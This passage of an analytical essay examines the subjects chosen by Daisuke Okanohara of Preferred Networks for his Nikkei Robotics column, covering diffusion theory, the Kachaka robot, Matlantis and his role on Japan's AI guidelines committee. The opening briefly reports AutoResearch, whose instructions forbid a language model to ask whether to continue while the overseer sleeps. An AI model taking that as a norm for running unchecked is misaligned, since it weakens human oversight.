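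He advised breaking work into tasks of a suitable size, limiting what the agent can see and do, and continuing to check and step in. Earlier in the talk, he had shown AutoResearch, a program in which a language model improves the training of another language model overnight. Its written instructions forbid the model to ask whether it should continue, because the person in charge may be asleep.

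## What the choice of subjects shows

In the slides of his April 2026 talk, which Japan's Ministry of Finance published, Okanohara says that several hundred thousand AI papers appear every year, and hundreds of new results and programs every day. His column is monthly, so tens of thousands of papers appear for every subject he picks. His choices should therefore give some idea of what he considers important, although his company's business and the needs of a robotics magazine's readers could also explain them.

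### The known titles

Public records give only a few titles. Those from the magazine are the titles of four numbered installments and the diffusion article, which probably belongs to the column. That makes five titles, out of about 120 installments published by July 2025. The National Diet Library's record of Okanohara's book lists two of its 73 items.

| Subject | Known titles | Number |
|---|---|---|
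| Theory of learning | "Why Can Deep Learning Learn So Well?" (book, item 1-1); "The Manifold Hypothesis: How to Model Real-World Data" (book, item 1-2) | 2 |
| Generative models | "Diffusion Models" (magazine, undated); "Flow Matching" (installment 92) | 2 |
| Language and foundation models | "Foundation Model" (installment 84); "ChatGPT/GPT-4" (installment 94) | 2 |
| Robots | "Kachaka" (installment 93) | 1 |
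| Vision and 3D; reinforcement learning; simulation and science; hardware; safety and society | None | 0 |

The empty row is weak evidence, because if a tenth of all installments were about hardware, five titles drawn at random would still include none 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Even a subject that filled a quarter of the column would be missing 24% of the time. The five magazine titles also aren't a random draw, since the four with dates all fall between July 2022 and May 2023. For the same reason, they can't be used to tell whether Okanohara changed his subjects after the book came out.

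The two book items at least show where he chose to begin. Item 1-2 covers the manifold hypothesis, a proposed explanation of why learning from real data is possible. A black-and-white photograph with a million pixels is a list of a million numbers, and nearly all such lists look like static rather than real things. If a camera films a cup on a turntable, thousands of pixels change from one picture to the next, but a single number, the angle, determines them all, so the pictures lie along a curve. If the cup also moves towards the camera, two numbers determine each picture, and the pictures form a surface. According to the hypothesis, most natural data lie close to such a surface (a manifold), which has far fewer dimensions than the data have numbers. If so, a network has to learn only the shape of the surface, which takes far fewer examples than learning about every possible image.

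In his 2023 workshop slides, Okanohara's drawing of how a diffusion model removes noise relies on the same idea. The subjects he chose for the book's first chapter and for his articles on generative models are therefore more closely related than they appear in a table.

### Three consecutive months in 2023

Installments 92 to 94 are the only consecutive ones whose titles appear in the catalogues. Their subjects have little in common: a new training method, a household robot from a PFN subsidiary, and a widely discussed piece of software.

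Research interest best explains why Okanohara wrote about flow matching. The method was five months old, so few of the magazine's readers could have had a use for it yet, and PFN had no obvious product to promote with it. He lectured to researchers on the subject that same month. His book on diffusion models won the Okawa Publishing Prize, as he notes in the slides of a May 2024 talk to Japan's education ministry.

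He has since done research on diffusion himself. Before training a diffusion model, the developer must decide how quickly to add noise at each stage. *Speed-Accuracy Relations for Diffusion Models* (Ikeda, Uda, Okanohara and colleagues, 2025) examines how this decision limits the accuracy of the data the model later generates. It treats the spreading noise as a physical process and applies thermodynamics to it. Such a process produces entropy, a measure of waste, at a rate that grows with the square of its speed. If it covers a distance of 10 in two equal periods, it produces 5² + 5² = 50 units of entropy at a steady pace, but 8² + 2² = 68 if it covers 8 of the 10 in the first period.

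Ikeda and colleagues proved that the entropy produced while noise is added sets an upper limit on how much an error in the starting noise can carry over into the generated data. The limit is lowest when the distribution moves from data to noise at constant speed along the shortest path, given by optimal transport. They checked the inequalities numerically for several noise schedules and on real images. The result gives a theoretical basis for Okanohara's remark in his 2023 slides that the choice of noise levels is "actually very important", and it develops the comparison with thermodynamics he made there.

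The news is enough to explain the choice of subject for installment 94. GPT-4 was two months old, and the title is a question any engineer who had tried ChatGPT would have wanted answered. Installment 93, on Kachaka, has the only known title about a product from his own company's group, so it is the best test of whether business influenced the column.

### Kachaka

The full title of installment 93 is 「カチャカ スマートファニチャー空間を実現するエンジン」, roughly "Kachaka: The Engine for Creating Smart-Furniture Spaces". The National Diet Library's record doesn't include the article's text, so it doesn't show which parts of the technology Okanohara explained. The word "engine" suggests that he wrote more about how the robot works than about what it is like to live with.

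Two months after the installment, the lifestyle magazine OPENERS reported the robot's release in *Kachaka* (2023). According to the article, it was the first home robot from Preferred Robotics, which had already developed robots for businesses. Kachaka docks with a matching shelf, the Kachaka Shelf, and carries it to a set place when someone asks aloud or uses an app. A user could have a shelf of books brought to the sofa and returned afterwards.

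The robot was soon connected to language models, the subject of the next installment. In December 2023, Watanabe (2023) presented the combination for Preferred Robotics at a Microsoft event for start-ups, in *カチャカ LLM連携* ("Connecting Kachaka to LLMs"). Preferred Networks (2024) described how it works in slides it showed the education ministry the following March. The user gives an instruction in any words, and a language model translates it into calls to the robot's API, the set of commands that other software can send the robot. If someone says "I'd like to read now", for example, the model could choose the command that moves a shelf and fill in "bookshelf" and "sofa".

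In such a design, the language model interprets the request and the robot's own software finds the route and avoids obstacles, so each program does a job it can do well. Because the language model doesn't steer, the robot could bring the wrong shelf to the wrong room if a request is misunderstood, but it shouldn't drive into a wall.

Preferred Robotics has also taken Kachaka into factories, where many of *Nikkei Robotics*' readers work. A January 2026 leaflet (Preferred Robotics, 2026) describes a business version, Kachaka Pro, at a large maker of car parts. The robot waits under a conveyor for finished goods. When a worker presses a button, it carries them about 20 metres to the inspection area, and an inspector presses another button to send it back. At an electronics manufacturer, a robot arm in the parts store loads Kachaka, and the factory's software directs it to one of the production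 lines, 30 to 100 metres away.

Preferred Robotics estimates in its leaflet that the robot saves 20 hours of walking a month at the first company and 44 at the second. It calculated the hours from the customers' figures for distance and number of trips, assuming a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, so 44 hours is about 190 kilometres. The estimates exclude any time workers spend looking after the robot. The company also puts the savings in labour costs at 157,000 and 345,000 yen a month, which is probably too high. Its hourly rate of $52.30 comes from an international comparison of labour productivity, the value an hour of work produces, and employers normally pay much less than that for the hour.

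The leaflet, which Okanohara didn't write, shows what readers need from an article about a company's own robot. An insider can explain why the engineers rejected other designs, how often the robot gets stuck and what it took to fix that. Research papers rarely contain such details, and an outside journalist would struggle to get them. Okanohara was PFN's head of research when installment 93 appeared, and by May 2024 he was also a director of Preferred Robotics.

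The same position makes his judgement harder to rely on. He had a reason to leave out competitors' robots and any weakness that might put off buyers, and some of what he knew would have been trade secrets. A reader can't tell whether a favourable account reflects the robot's quality or the author's loyalty. The best signs of a fair article would be a comparison with a rival, a failure rate, or a task that Kachaka can't do.

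Readers probably knew about the connection, because the magazine's biography of Okanohara in installment 92, a month earlier, gave his post at PFN. The printed magazine would have to be checked to see whether installment 93 also explained that PFN was the parent company of the robot's maker.

### Research, business or readers

PFN's business is a weak explanation for the column as a whole, because it could explain almost any subject in deep learning. On its website, Preferred Networks describes its business as the vertical integration of computer science, from semiconductors to applications. In the May 2024 slides, Okanohara lists fields of application from factories and drug discovery to entertainment and education, and nearly every method he might write about has a possible use in one of them.

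Matlantis, the materials simulator, is an example of how the parts of the business depend on each other. Researchers normally predict how atoms behave with first-principles calculations, which approximately solve the equations of quantum mechanics. These calculations are slow, and with common methods, doubling the number of atoms requires about eight times as much computation. According to its March 2024 slides, Preferred Networks ran such calculations for many molecules and crystals and trained a neural network on the results.

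A network of this kind takes in the positions of the atoms and outputs their energy. The forces follow from how the energy changes when an atom moves. If moving an atom 0.1 units to the right lowers the energy by 0.2, a force of 2 is pushing it to the right. The program moves every atom slightly in response to the forces, then runs the network again. Repeating this simulates the material over time without solving the quantum equations at each step.

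Producing the training data took a great deal of computing power, which Preferred Networks could supply itself. According to an April 2024 company fact sheet, its supercomputer MN-3, built around its own MN-Core processors, topped the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency, three times in 2020 and 2021. If the company's business had determined the column's subjects, chips and materials simulation should appear often. Neither appears in the known titles, but there are too few of them for this to count much against the explanation. The book's printed contents pages would be a much better test.

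The book's theoretical items are stronger evidence against a purely commercial motive. The book opens with the manifold hypothesis. Nobody sells a product based on it, and an author who wanted to promote PFN would be unlikely to start there.

Okanohara wrote about foundation models in installment 84, published in July 2022, before PFN built its own large language model, PLaMo-100B. In an interview with GENIAC, the Japanese economy ministry's programme for developing generative AI, PFN's engineers explain that they built the model from scratch and had time for only one training run, so it had to succeed. They spent most of their effort on preparation, especially collecting and cleaning enough good Japanese text. PFN wasn't yet advertising such a model when Okanohara wrote the installment, but he may already have been considering one.

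The needs of the magazine's readers explain the choice of subjects less well than one might expect, since only one of the five magazine titles is about a robot. Still, image generators and language models have turned out to matter for robotics. The March 2024 slides from Preferred Networks present video generators as "world models", which predict what will happen next in a scene and could let developers test a machine in simulation. Their example is GAIA-1, a 9-billion-parameter model from the British self-driving company Wayve. According to the slides, better world models are a matter of time, given more data and larger networks. A robotics engineer who had learned about diffusion from the magazine would have been better prepared for this development, whether or not Okanohara had it in mind.

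The column most likely grew out of his job. According to his July 2025 biography (Preferred Networks, 2025), he is in charge of the company's technology strategy and all its research and development. Someone in that position has to read new research constantly and judge which of it will last, even without a column to write. That would explain why he covered a five-month-old training method, a robot from his own group and ChatGPT one after another within three months. It would also explain why the research and business explanations are so hard to separate, since his work was to turn research into business.

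### Safety and governance

None of the known titles mentions safety, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or governance. Installment 94 may still have covered part of the subject. According to its title, it explains why ChatGPT can converse like a person, and a good explanation has to include RLHF, the training on human preferences that OpenAI developed as an alignment method.

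The format also favours techniques, because three pages are enough to explain a method to an engineer who already knows the basics. A question such as who should be liable for an AI system's mistakes can't be explained step by step in the same way, and readers of a robotics magazine would be more likely to look elsewhere for it.

Okanohara has dealt with such questions outside the magazine. In the May 2024 slides, he lists himself as a member of the committee for the AI事業者ガイドライン, the Japanese government's guidelines for businesses that develop, provide or use AI. He also took part in a round-table discussion on AI for "next-generation leaders". He wrote a book for general readers on whether large language models are a new kind of intelligence, and his April 2026 talk covered some of the dangers of using them.

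Okanohara's committee seat shows that he helped make the rules, but not what he argued for. He was then representative director of PFN and president of two of its subsidiaries, including Preferred Elements, so the guidelines applied to his own companies. He was in a similar position in May 2024, when he gave a talk titled 「今後の生成AIに必要な研究開発」 ("The Research and Development That Generative AI Will Need") to a ministry panel on which areas of information science are strategically important. In his opening slides, he presented PFN as a supplier of large models and the computing power to run them. A government can hardly avoid this conflict of interest if it wants advice from people who build such systems, and Okanohara listed his company posts on the first page.
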